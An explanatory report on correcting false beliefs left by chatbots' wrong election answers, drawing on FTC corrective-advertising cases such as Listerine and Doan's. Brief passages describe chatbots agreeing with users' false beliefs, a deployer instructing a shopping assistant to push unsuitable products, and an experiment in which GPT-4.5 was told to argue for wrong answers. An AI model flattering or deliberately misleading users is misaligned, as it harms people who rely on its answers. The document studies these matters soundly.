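# Remedying false beliefs after an AI system has misled its users

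## Why is it not enough to fix the AI system?

AI systems such as chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, and some of the answers are false. A firm that discovers a false answer can usually change the system so that the next person gets a better one, but people who read the earlier answer may go on believing it. This residual belief, the false belief that remains after the misleading message has stopped, needs a separate remedy. Regulators faced the same problem in advertising decades ago, and sometimes ordered firms to run new advertisements to correct false beliefs left by the old ones. Whether AI firms should do something similar, and whether it would work, is much less settled.

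Fixing an AI system does not correct the beliefs of people it has already misled, or of people they have told. Fortune (2024) reported that when testers put basic voting questions to five AI models in early 2024, four answered that Nevada closes registration weeks before Election Day, although the state allows same-day registration. Suppose a chatbot gives voters this answer one day in October, and the firm notices and fixes the error the next day. Anyone who asks from then on gets the right answer, but an unregistered voter who asked the day before still thinks it is too late to register. She thinks she has her answer, so she has no reason to ask again, and she may stay home on Election Day. She may also tell a roommate who has never used the chatbot, and a volunteer who asked the same question may have printed the wrong date on a flyer.

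The firm could do four things about the error:

- Stopping the error means changing the system so that it no longer gives the false answer. This protects people who have not asked yet.
- Retraction is a statement by the source that it withdraws an earlier claim, with or without the true answer. A notice on the firm's website that its chatbot gave wrong dates for Nevada would be a retraction, and the voter would see it only if she happened to visit the page.
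- Notification is a message to the particular people who received the false claim, telling them so. An email saying that yesterday's answer about registration was unreliable would reach her, but she still would not know whether she can vote.
- Correction says that the claim is false and gives the true account in its place: Nevada has same-day registration, so she can still register and vote.

One message can accomplish the last three. Even a good correction has limits. Some of the misled people will never see it, and a claim can keep affecting people's reasoning after they learn it is false (psychologists call this the continued influence effect).

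Even a complete fix to an AI system can leave the people it misled with false beliefs. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable factual error. In January and February 2026, in a smaller set of states, the testers found none. This improvement helped people who asked in 2026 but did nothing for voters who had read a wrong answer the previous autumn. Around February 2, Google also began replacing its written summaries on election questions with lists of links. A voter who repeated her question after that would often have found a single stock sentence and about ten links, with no sign that an earlier summary had been wrong.

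### How AI systems mislead, and how this differs from advertising

An advertisement is public and shows everyone the same words, so a regulator can read a misleading claim and order the firm to publish a correction. A chatbot's answer is usually private and worded for one person, and the system may never produce it again. However, the firm often has a log of the answer, whereas an advertiser rarely has a record of who saw its advertisement. How much these differences matter depends on how the falsehood arose.

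Isolated fabrications are the hardest errors to trace. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. In two of those answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. The same model often got a point right in one answer and wrong in another. Utah, for example, asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number but can still count a ballot without it through a signature check. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. A firm that investigated a complaint by asking its own model the direct question could easily get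 a correct answer and conclude that nothing had gone wrong, so the log would be the only good evidence of what the user read.

Other errors are much the same for nearly everyone who asks. Arizona voters whose ballot signature does not match the one on file have a few days after the election to fix it. In 2026 they had five calendar days, until Sunday, November 8, but five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days, which would have been Tuesday, November 10. Because accuracy on Arizona was low for all the models, De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that they all lacked easily discoverable, current information. If so, a voter who double-checked with a second chatbot would probably have got the same wrong date. This kind of error is closest to a misleading advertisement, since one correction would serve everybody, and its audience can be larger than any advertiser's. Xu,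 Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, reach over 2 billion users, who may not realize that AI wrote what they are reading.

When an AI system flatters a user by agreeing with her false belief, the mistake starts with her. If the system later withdraws its agreement, she still has whatever reasons she had for the belief. Such agreement seems to be rare when a user first asks about a well-known election myth. De la Fuente and colleagues asked 300 leading questions in English, and the models affirmed the false claim in 4 answers. But each conversation was only one question long, and the researchers warn that longer exchanges could go worse.

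Sometimes an AI system misleads users because it was instructed to. A deployer (a business that uses an AI system in its own service) can instruct a shopping assistant to push a product whether or not it suits the customer. The provider, the company that developed the system, then has no malfunction to repair. The deployer has to change the instruction, and it also seems the natural party to owe customers a correction, even where the provider holds the logs.

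A firm can also make false claims about its product, for instance by saying that officials have checked a chatbot's election answers when none have. Such a claim is ordinary advertising with a fixed, public text, so the old remedies for false advertising should apply to it most easily. The claim also does further damage, because people who believe it have more reason to trust each answer the chatbot then gives.

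### How often voters get wrong answers

The largest recent test comes from the 2026 midterm elections. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reported results for seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the work, and the testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The choice of service affected the results more than the choice of question. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's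 and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

At a rate of 5.9%, a million such questions would produce about 59,000 answers that could mislead a voter. That estimate is probably somewhat too high for actual use, because ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot in the United States, did better than average. Many people would still encounter such an error, each on their own.

De la Fuente and colleagues found similar error rates. In their study, 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate. They chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in litigation, so the national figure may be lower. They also accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which can lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps.

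These results contrast with the error rate of zero that States United found at the start of the year, most likely because the questions were different. States United asked standard questions about three states, while de la Fuente and colleagues included many about unusual or newly changed rules, which often produced their worst results. In Pennsylvania, for instance, a 2025 court ruling established that a missing or wrong date on the envelope cannot by itself disqualify a mail ballot. All six models gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages. So the routine errors may be mostly gone, with the remaining ones concentrated on the rules voters are least likely to know.

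### Whether users find out for themselves

Firms might reasonably leave people to protect themselves if people could tell when an AI system was unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether they can. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an advisor. In the first three experiments the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct.

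The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. With some participants it argued for the right answer every time, and with others it argued for the wrong answer every time. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

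| Experiment | Feedback | Switched to an assistant that had always been right | Switched to an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, getting four out of four answers wrong did not make participants less likely to follow the assistant. (The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant.) Experiment 3 is the stronger evidence because the researchers assigned feedback at random within one experiment and made the last question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant therefore always argued for a false answer to people who were sure of the correct one, and nearly half of those without feedback gave way, even though it had been wrong throughout. Feedback helped a great deal, but in Experiment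 1, where participants felt unsure about the last question, 61% still followed an assistant that they had just seen fail four times.

The participants doubted some of the false answers, but this did not make them cautious about the assistant. In Experiment 2 they rated the consistently wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the consistently right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In the opening conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, they switched to the assistant's answer 57% of the time when it was false and 84% when it was true. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to hold their ground on one point without being confident enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. Participants also could not tell why an assistant was wrong. Even with feedback, they thought honest error was about as likely as an instruction to mislead, although every false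 answer resulted from an instruction.

Experiment 4, which compared GPT-5 with human advisors, suggests that people trust an AI system before it has earned that trust. In the first conversation, participants who disagreed with their advisor switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. They lost their high trust in the AI system only when they saw it fail.

The look of an answer does little to help users judge its accuracy either. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 participants that varied the tone of AI answers and their level of detail, meaning facts, statistics and cited sources. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. But in the election tests of de la Fuente and colleagues, the number and type of sources a model cited had no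 clear relation to its accuracy. The only useful warning sign was a lack of sources, since only about a third of the answers without any were complete.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to voting errors. The assistants were instructed to persuade, whereas most wrong deadlines are accidents. Participants had no money at stake, and a voter may take more care. The researchers measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so the results do not show how long false beliefs last. However, people usually ask a chatbot for a deadline because they do not know it, and across the four experiments, participants who were unsure of their answer moved toward a false one about as readily as toward a true one.

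People also rarely get the kind of feedback that helped in the experiments. The Arizona voter who relies on the old deadline learns the truth on November 10, two days too late, and the Nevada voter who stays home may never learn it. A correction from the firm could provide that feedback while there is still time to act, if people believe it. In the experiments, the researchers' own screen showed the right answer, and participants had little reason to doubt it. Jones and colleagues leave open how much authority a source needs before its feedback can weaken people's reliance on an AI system, and a firm that has just given out a wrong answer may not have much.

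## When can a regulator order a firm to correct what it said?

A firm has little commercial reason to tell customers that it misled them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can order corrective advertising when a firm's earlier advertising created or strengthened a false belief that is likely to outlast that advertising. The agency has rarely used this power since the 1970s. The power covers only deception in commerce, so it fits a firm's false claims about its chatbot much better than a chatbot's wrong answer about voting.

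### Why an order to stop seemed too weak

The FTC traditionally responded to a false advertisement with a cease-and-desist order, which forbids the firm to repeat the claim. *Correcting Corrective Advertising* (Gupta, 2023) traces the alternative, corrective advertising, to a group of law students called Students Opposing Unfair Practices, or SOUP. In the late 1960s they objected to Campbell's advertisements that used hidden marbles to hold up the soup's solid ingredients. The FTC dropped that case in 1972 without ordering a correction, but in 1971 ITT Continental Baking had already accepted a consent order (a binding settlement without a trial) that led to a corrective advertisement for its Profile Bread. In it, a celebrity explained that Profile had seven fewer calories per slice because the slices were thinner, and that it would not make anyone lose weight, before praising the taste.

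An order to stop making a false claim lets the firm keep whatever the claim earned. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1977), in *Warner-lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, observed that FTC proceedings usually take years, by which time the campaign has probably succeeded. An advertiser who lies knowingly therefore has "nothing to lose but attorneys' fees." A stop order also leaves buyers with the false belief, and they keep spending money because of it. Wright's court justified corrective advertising mainly by the need to correct buyers' beliefs, so an advertiser that believed its claim can face the same order as one that lied.

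### The Listerine case

From 1921, Listerine mouthwash was advertised to the public as helping with colds and sore throats. The FTC filed a complaint against its maker, Warner-Lambert, in 1972. After hearings with 46 witnesses, it found the claims false because viruses cause colds and gargling cannot deliver enough of Listerine's ingredients to the places where those viruses enter the body. The company relied on a four-year study of schoolchildren, but the comparison group did not gargle for two years and then gargled with colored water that did not smell or taste like Listerine.

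In December 1975 the FTC ordered the company to stop making the claims and to put a correction in every Listerine advertisement: "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity." The correction had to begin with the words "Contrary to prior advertising." In print, it had to be at least as large as the main text. On television, viewers had to see and hear it at the same time, with no music behind it. The duty would last until the company had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, its average annual budget over the previous decade. Because the duty depended on spending rather than time, the company could postpone it by advertising less but could not wait it out.

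Warner-Lambert appealed, arguing that the FTC's governing law mentions only orders to cease and desist. The court disagreed by two votes to one, reasoning that a true advertisement can still mislead because of what came before it. The Royal Baking Powder Company, for example, had advertised for 60 years that it used cream of tartar. When it switched to cheaper phosphate, it removed every mention of cream of tartar but kept the familiar label design and did not announce the change. An earlier court had agreed with the FTC that this deceived buyers. Similarly, a Listerine advertisement that did not mention colds would still sell bottles to people who thought Listerine treated colds.

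Judge Robb dissented. He argued that once the company dropped the cold claims, its new advertisements would contain nothing to correct, and the order would restrict truthful advertising for a product that does freshen breath. He also pointed to a 1975 law that lets courts order "public notification" of a deceptive practice, but only if a reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Robb asked why Congress would have needed to pass that law if the FTC already had such a power. Wright replied that public notification is for past customers, whereas the Listerine statement was for future ones. The distinction probably made little difference for mouthwash, which people buy repeatedly. It matters more when a false belief harms someone who will never buy from the firm again, because the court's reasoning gives the FTC much less support in that case.

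The company also argued that the order violated its freedom of speech. In 1976 the Supreme Court had extended First Amendment protection to commercial advertising, but not to false or misleading advertising. Wright held that future Listerine advertisements would mislead without the statement the FTC required, and that merely ordering the company to stop making the claim would leave people believing it. However, a correction may go no further than necessary, and the court struck out "Contrary to prior advertising." Wright thought the phrase could only attract attention to the correction or humiliate the company. The order's rules on size and sound already made the correction noticeable enough. Humiliation might be appropriate for a deliberate fraud, but the company may have acted in good faith, since the FTC had reviewed the cold claims five times between 1932 and 1962 without taking action.

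This edit removed the retraction, so someone who saw the final version would learn that Listerine does not help with colds, but not that the company had ever claimed it did. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1978, as Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine* reported, so the correction came about six years after the complaint.

### The two-part test

The court approved the test that the FTC had used, which asks two factual questions:

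- Did the advertising play a substantial part in creating or reinforcing a false belief among the public?
- Would that belief linger after the advertising stopped?

The best evidence in the Listerine case was the company's own market research. About 70% of the consumers surveyed recalled colds and sore throats as a main theme of Listerine's advertising, and 64% still did in summer, after about six months without cold advertisements. About 60% rated Listerine one of the best mouthwashes for colds and sore throats. One expert expected that figure to hold for two years, and another expected it to fall by no more than 5% a year.

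Wright suggested that courts might sometimes presume that the answer to both questions is yes, since otherwise companies "may be wasting their massive advertising budgets." The FTC found the test harder to meet. *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part* lists three later cases, all concerning painkillers, in which the agency considered corrective advertising after a full hearing and did not order it. In one of them, the maker of Anacin had spent $204 million over more than 12 years on a campaign that claimed its product was superior.

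### The Doan's case

Swindle wrote in 1999 about a fourth painkiller, a back-pain pill called Doan's. A 1987 survey for its new owner, Ciba-Geigy (later part of Novartis), had found that the brand had a weak image compared with Tylenol and Advil. From 1988 to 1996 the company ran 15-second television commercials that showed Doan's next to rival packages and said it had an ingredient the others lacked. This was true, but no study had shown that the ingredient worked better.

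Commissioner Sheila Anthony wrote for the majority in *Opinion of the Commission* that the commercials were deceptive. Under FTC law, an advertisement is deceptive if it makes a claim that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning important enough to affect what people buy or do with the product. The firm's intent is irrelevant. Swindle agreed that the commercials were deceptive but did not think the evidence justified a correction.

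To show that the advertising had changed beliefs, the FTC's lawyers compared the 1987 survey with one from 1996. Relative to rival brands, belief in Doan's superior effectiveness had risen by 0.5 to 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, and belief in its special ingredient had risen even more. The commercials had not mentioned safety, and belief that Doan's was safe had not risen. The safety question was a sensible check because a general improvement in the brand's reputation should have raised all three beliefs. But the comparison is only rough, because the two surveys used different methods and questions.

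The lawyers relied mainly on the 1996 survey, backed by expert testimony, to show that the belief would linger. Six months after the campaign ended, 77% of Doan's users thought Doan's was better than other brands for back pain, as did 45% of people who knew the brand but did not use it.

Novartis offered its own surveys, which included people who had never heard of Doan's. Anthony preferred to count only people who knew the brand, since nobody else could have a false belief about it. One of the Novartis surveys also reached only 35 Doan's users, compared with 190 Tylenol users. Novartis pointed out that only 2% to 8% of test viewers recalled a superiority message one to three days after seeing the commercials. Anthony answered that people can keep a belief after they forget the advertisement that led to it, as one of the company's experts had conceded.

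Swindle's better objection was that 62% of Advil users and 61% of Motrin users in the same 1996 survey said their own brand was the best for back pain, although neither brand had advertised specifically for it. Much of the 77% was therefore probably ordinary brand loyalty. The FTC's expert, Michael Mazis, had adjusted for this and found that about 20% to 25% more people believed in Doan's superiority than in the other brands'. This smaller gap is the main evidence for the order, but it may have causes other than the commercials, since the survey did not ask whether people had seen them.

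The administrative judge who first heard the case had refused to order a correction, partly because there was "no certainty" that one was needed. Anthony rejected this standard because nobody can be certain about the future. The FTC only had to show that the belief was more likely than not to linger, and it could infer this partly from the campaign. Novartis and its predecessor had spent $65 million over eight years, and the commercials had reached 80% to 90% of their target audience at least 20 times a year.

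Swindle thought a correction made sense only if people still held the belief while the order was in force. The order would run from July 1999 until at least July 2000. The commercials had stopped in May 1996, and the survey covered only the first six months after that. Mazis had testified that the belief would last "for quite some time," but he gave no number of years.

This is a strong objection, and the majority had little evidence against it beyond Mazis's opinion and studies of earlier corrective campaigns. But most of the delay came from the legal process, and strictly requiring proof that a belief will last for years would reward firms for litigating slowly. The appeals court upheld the order in August 2000, calling the evidence "thin and somewhat fragmentary" but sufficient (*Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc., Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission*, on FindLaw).

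Novartis had to state that Doan's was an effective pain reliever but that no evidence showed it worked better than others for back pain. The message had to appear for at least one year and until Novartis had spent about $8 million on Doan's advertising, a typical year's budget. Under these two conditions, Novartis could neither finish early with a short, expensive burst of advertising nor wait out the year without advertising. The FTC's lawyers had wanted the message to run until surveys showed that the false belief had fallen to a set level, but the commissioners refused.

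They also exempted television and radio advertisements of 15 seconds or less, because the correction would leave too little time for anything else. The commercials that had spread the false belief were 15 seconds long, so Novartis could keep running commercials of that length without the correction. The correction did have to appear on the package, where people may overlook it. In the company's test of a package, 15% of people said without prompting that Doan's was no more effective than other pain relievers. In Mazis's test of newspaper inserts, 38% gave a similar answer.

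By then the courts had a standard test for rules on commercial speech that is not itself misleading. The government's interest must be substantial, and the rule must directly advance it and go no further than necessary. The majority thought the order passed this test. Swindle thought the FTC should first have considered requiring a correction only on labels or in shop displays, since 31% of back-pain sufferers did not know Doan's and had no false belief to correct. The appeals court dealt with the issue briefly, holding that an order that meets the two-part test is not too broad.

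### Notices to individual customers

The FTC had already tried a narrower approach. Swindle noted that a 1994 settlement required the fuel company Unocal to mail a corrective brochure to its credit-card customers in five states where it had made deceptive claims.

A 2021 settlement did the same by email. Marc Grisham's business, Inmate Call, had sold "unlimited minutes" plans to the families and friends of prisoners, but the plans included no talk time. According to Law360's *FTC Seeks Early Win In Fake Inmate Calling Plan Case* (2021), the FTC told the court that at least 12,000 customers had lost about $1.2 million. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2021) gave the agency 10 days to identify the customers and Grisham 30 days to email each one individually. The email could contain no other message about the business. Grisham also had to post a notice on his websites for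 two years.

The email included everything that the Listerine statement left out. It told customers that they were receiving it because they had bought a plan, repeated the false claim, explained that the plans did not remove the per-minute charges, and said where to buy calls that would work. In the terms used here, it was a notification, retraction and correction in one message. But Grisham agreed to send it, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose such a notice on a firm that objected. The email also came late, since the false advertising dated back to at least 2016.

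Gupta argues that corrective orders are rare mostly because of the work involved. For each case, the FTC has to decide the wording, channels, duration and budget, and then monitor the firm. Firms can also fight an order for years, as the tobacco companies did in a separate case. Gupta proposes that the agency standardize these terms and presume in favor of a correction whenever a case meets the two-part test. The remedy has become more important since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its preferred legal route to get refunds for consumers.

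European law also addresses residual belief. *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), which covers unfair commercial practices, lets each member state decide whether to give courts or authorities the power to order a corrective statement. The stated purpose is to eliminate the "continuing effects" of an unfair practice, and the power applies only after a final decision has ordered the firm to stop.

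### Applying the test to a chatbot's answer

Some of the law on corrective advertising is well suited to the case of the unregistered Nevada voter whom a chatbot wrongly told that it was too late to register. The firm could not defend itself by calling the error an accident, because intent does not matter. Its log might also show where her belief came from more directly than the surveys did in the Doan's case. The test could also cover a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake, because reinforcing a false belief is enough.

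Other parts of the test fit her case badly. The test concerns beliefs among the public, and she may be the only person who saw that answer. The outdated Arizona deadline that five of six models gave comes closer to a public belief. The evidence that beliefs about Listerine and Doan's would linger also depended on years of repetition, while she read one answer once. But her belief can do harm even if it lasts only until Election Day, long before a case like Listerine's would be over.

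The largest obstacle is that the FTC's power depends on commercial deception. A registration deadline is not a claim about a product, and the firm gains nothing if she doesn't vote. The reasoning in the Listerine case does not help, because the firm's later answers to other people do not exploit her mistake about Nevada. The FTC could argue that the firm had misled her about how reliable its chatbot was. But an order on that basis would naturally correct her view of the chatbot, and she might still not know that she can register. A court would probably also be more skeptical of ordering a firm to make statements about voting than about mouthwash, since the government has more freedom to regulate commercial speech.

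The law fits much better when the falsehood helps to sell something, as when a firm makes false claims about its own chatbot. The FTC has taken action against the AI firm Workado over the advertised accuracy of its AI-text detector. It is also fairly ordinary commercial deception when a shopping assistant makes false claims about a product on its deployer's instructions, even though each customer reads different words. In that case, the prison-calling email would be a better model for the correction than the Listerine statement, because the deployer may know exactly which customers to write to.

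## Did corrective advertising change what consumers believed?

Corrective advertising did change beliefs, but much less in real life than in the laboratory. In experiments, a single correction of Listerine's claims about colds cut the researchers' measure of false belief by more than half. After 18 months of corrections in the company's own national advertising, two surveys found drops of roughly 10% to 20%, some of which might have happened anyway. Companies had also feared that corrections would damage their reputations and discredit their truthful claims. Some experiments supported these fears, but the real campaign seems to have done little harm.

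### Laboratory experiments

Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, in *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, counted seven studies of Listerine corrections, of which five were experiments and two were public surveys about the real campaign. Researchers had started with other products, including the diet soft drink and suntan lotion in Dyer and Kuehl's *The "Corrective Advertising" Remedy of the FTC* (1974). By the end of the decade, the results were still "mixed and somewhat inconsistent," according to Lamb and Stutts's *The impact of corrective advertising upon consumers' attitudes, beliefs, and behavior* (1979).

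The experiments by Armstrong and colleagues are the easiest to compare with the real campaign, because one of them used the real commercial. Gurol and Sotnick describe the procedure in *Does Corrective Advertising Affect the True Claims?* Students watched an old Listerine commercial in which one mother tells another that her family gets fewer colds because she makes them gargle twice a day. Commercials for a food product and a finance company disguised the purpose of the study. The students then rated how true various claims about Listerine were and how much each would matter to them when buying mouthwash. After watching a correction, they gave the ratings again.

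For each of three false claims, the researchers multiplied a student's belief in the claim by its importance to that student, then added the results. They reasoned that a false belief affects purchases more when people care about it.

Two of the corrections were made for the research. In both, an actor said that, contrary to prior advertising, Listerine would not prevent or cure colds, because viruses cause colds and Listerine does not kill viruses. He introduced himself as a representative of Warner-Lambert in one version and of the FTC in the other. The third was the real correction, an old commercial about bad breath with the court-approved sentence spliced in.

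| Correction | Score before | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real commercial | 8.1 | 3.1 | 62% |
| Actor speaking for the company | 5.3 | 1.4 | 73% |
| Actor speaking for the FTC | 8.2 | 2.4 | 71% |

Armstrong and colleagues found no significant difference between the real commercial and the FTC version. This is a little surprising, since the real commercial didn't explain viruses and mostly promoted mouthwash. The result suggests that one plain sentence can work quite well if people pay attention to it.

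A lower score could mean that students believed the claims less or that they cared less about them. After the company's version, the clearest change was that they cared less about whether a mouthwash helped with colds. After the FTC's version, they believed the claims less, but how important they considered them did not change significantly. Either change makes a false claim less profitable, but if a chatbot has told someone that it is too late to register to vote, only a change in belief would help them.

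These experiments also made correction look easier than it is. The students had watched the deceptive commercial shortly before the correction, and it had strengthened their false beliefs, so some of the false belief that the correction removed was only minutes old. They then answered questions right after the correction, before they had time to forget it.

Clark (1981), in *Deceptive Advertising*, showed 147 Michigan high school students advertisements for mouthwash, pantyhose and footwear, and measured their overall attitudes to the brands and their intentions to buy. Corrective advertisements made no significant difference, but neither did the deceptive ones, so there was little to correct. Overall attitude is also a poor measure of belief, since someone can stop believing that Listerine prevents colds and still like it.

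### The national Listerine campaign

The real corrections began to appear in the fall of 1978. Armstrong and colleagues summarize what two research teams found after 18 months. In their own survey, salient beliefs, a measure that combines belief and importance, fell by 21%. In the other study, by Michael Mazis, who later testified for the FTC in the Doan's case, belief fell by 11% and importance by 6%.

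It is unclear from the summary whether these figures are relative falls or percentage points. The 21% is probably relative, because a score made by multiplying two ratings is not a percentage of people. If Mazis's figures are relative too, a fall of 11% in belief and 6% in importance would lower the combined score by about 16%. That would be closer to the other survey's 21% than the 11% fall in belief alone.

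Whether the fall was 11% or 11 percentage points makes little practical difference for belief alone. Starting from about 60% in the company's own surveys, a relative fall of 11% would leave 53% of consumers holding the belief, and a fall of 11 points would leave 49%. Either way, about half would still hold it after a year and a half of corrections.

It is also unclear how much of the fall the corrections caused. They ran nationally, so there was no comparable group of consumers who could not have seen them. The best substitute is two expert forecasts from the FTC's hearings. If the belief would otherwise have held steady for two years, as one expert predicted, the corrections may have caused the whole decline. If it would have faded by 5% a year, the other expert's maximum, it would have fallen by 7.5% in 18 months without any correction, which is most of the 11% fall that Mazis found.

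Swindle, the commissioner who opposed the Doan's order, noted that Mazis expected a correction to work much faster than doing nothing, but that Mazis admitted, "We don't know how much faster."

The comparison could also understate the effect. Without the corrections, the company would have kept advertising Listerine, and the appeals court thought that even truthful advertisements would go on benefiting from the old cold claims. A fair test would need some cities to get ordinary Listerine commercials while others got the corrected ones. An AI firm could run a test like this far more easily, because it can send a correction to some of the affected users a few days before the rest and compare what the two groups believe. (For something as urgent as a voting deadline, it obviously should not make anyone wait.)

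### Why the campaign did less than the experiments

The simplest explanation is that people at home did not pay much attention. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the real correction was one new sentence in a commercial that viewers had already seen many times, so they might easily miss it. Participants in the laboratory had to watch. Research on the real campaign by Burke, a market research firm working for the FTC, also suggests this explanation. Gurol and Sotnick report that Burke found viewers understood the commercials as attempts to sell Listerine rather than to correct anything, and that adding the correction had not significantly changed how well the sales messages came across.

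Viewers' attention seems to have mattered more than the wording, because the same commercial did well when people had to watch it. The FTC had tried to prevent inattention with rules about size, sound and background music, which made the corrective sentence audible but could not make viewers care about it.

Repetition should have helped the real campaign, since viewers could see the correction many times and the students saw it once. But the company must have been spending no more than two-thirds of its old annual average on advertising, because the order covered only an average year's budget and, according to testimony that Swindle cites, the correction ran for at least 18 months. Inflation had also reduced what each dollar could buy.

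The belief was also old, as Listerine had been advertised to the public with claims about colds for half a century when the FTC filed its complaint. Swindle notes that the company had asked the same questions in its own research every quarter for eight years, and that the belief hardly dropped in the summers, when the cold advertisements paused. Many adults would have learned it as children, from parents who had seen the same claims.

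Personal experience probably also made the belief harder to correct. Most colds get better within a week or two whatever people do, so someone who gargles with Listerine will usually recover and may credit the Listerine. The FTC (1999) argued similarly in the Doan's case that experience with a product is a good guide only if people can judge objectively how well it works, which they cannot do with painkillers.

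In the 1996 survey from the Doan's case, 62% of Advil users thought Advil was better than other brands for back pain, compared with 31% of people who knew Advil but did not use it. For Tylenol the figures were 44% and 22%. Part of the gap must be because people buy brands they already believe in, but using a product also seems to strengthen the belief. A correction that reaches loyal users therefore has to overcome what they think they have seen for themselves.

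A chatbot's wrong answer about a registration deadline differs from the Listerine claims in most of these ways. The voter has usually read it only once, has no experience that seems to confirm it, and probably had no strong opinion beforehand. These differences should make her belief easier to correct. But she might ignore a notice from the firm as easily as viewers ignored a sentence in a mouthwash commercial, and she has days rather than 18 months to notice it.

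### News coverage and the STP campaign

People learn about a correction from news coverage and conversation as well as from advertisements. STP, which sold an oil additive, agreed to corrective advertising in February 1978. Clark explains that it did so to settle a case about its violation of an earlier FTC order. According to *The Role of Publicity in FTC Corrective Advertising Remedies* (1982), news coverage of the case, and the conversations it started, often changed what consumers thought about the brand.

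This makes the Listerine surveys even harder to interpret. The press covered that case too, and Time printed the full text of the correction in 1978, months before the first corrective commercial. If readers changed their minds because of news coverage before the first survey, the campaign would have looked less effective than it was. If they did so after that survey, it would have looked more effective.

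It also means that part of an order's effect may come from news coverage. An AI firm's correction might get similar coverage if the error affects a whole state, such as the outdated Arizona deadline for fixing a ballot signature, but newspapers are unlikely to report that one person in Nevada got a wrong answer.

Wilkie, McNeill and Mazis reviewed the FTC's whole program in 1984. Tangari, Kees and colleagues (2010) drew on that review and later work in *Can Corrective Ad Statements Based on U.S. v. Philip Morris USA Inc*. They concluded that corrective advertisements can change beliefs about a product but may leave some misperceptions in place, take years to work and have unintended effects.

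### Effects on the company's reputation

The FTC has said it orders corrections to inform consumers, not to punish companies. Advertisers argued that a company forced to contradict itself in public would lose too much credibility to keep competing. Psychologists had some reason to expect the opposite, because people tend to trust someone who argues against his own interests.

Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, in *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company and FTC Images*, tested this with 134 students. They used the two versions with the actor and had the students rate Warner-Lambert before and after. When the actor spoke for the company, its trustworthiness rating rose from 3.3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, although students also found it less warm. When he spoke for the FTC, the rating fell from 3.7 to 1.8. The rating hardly changed among students who saw no correction. Both versions reduced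 false beliefs about equally well, so the company gained nothing by letting the FTC make the correction.

That result probably depends on whether the admission seems voluntary. The company's version did not mention that the government had ordered it. In an earlier experiment on a gasoline additive, described by Armstrong and colleagues, H. Keith Hunt found that a company lost a good deal of credibility when it had to admit in its own advertisement that earlier claims were false. In Dyer and Kuehl's experiment, a strongly worded correction made the company seem more trustworthy if it came from the company and more unscrupulous if it came from the FTC, but these effects appeared in print and not on the radio. Gurol and Kaynak (1984), in *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image*, also found effects on reputation in experiments in the United States and Canada.

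*The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) analyzed four waves of national telephone surveys taken during the real campaign and found a small but statistically significant drop in Warner-Lambert's reputation. These surveys also had no control group, so the drop may have had other causes, including the news coverage. It was much smaller than the ruinous damage advertisers had predicted.

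The effect of a correction also depends on people's earlier opinion of the company. Johar (1996), in *Intended and Unintended Effects of Corrective Advertising on Beliefs and Evaluations*, found that people who already disliked an advertiser thought less of its brand after a correction, while people who liked the advertiser did not. Opinions of the advertiser itself fell only among people who had liked it. Perhaps people who already distrusted the company had little respect left to lose, so they took the correction as a reason to doubt the product.

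If this pattern holds for AI, a well-liked firm that corrects its chatbot's mistakes would lose some goodwill, but people would trust the chatbot about as much as before. That would be only partly good, because people readily follow an AI system that keeps getting things wrong.

### Effects on true claims

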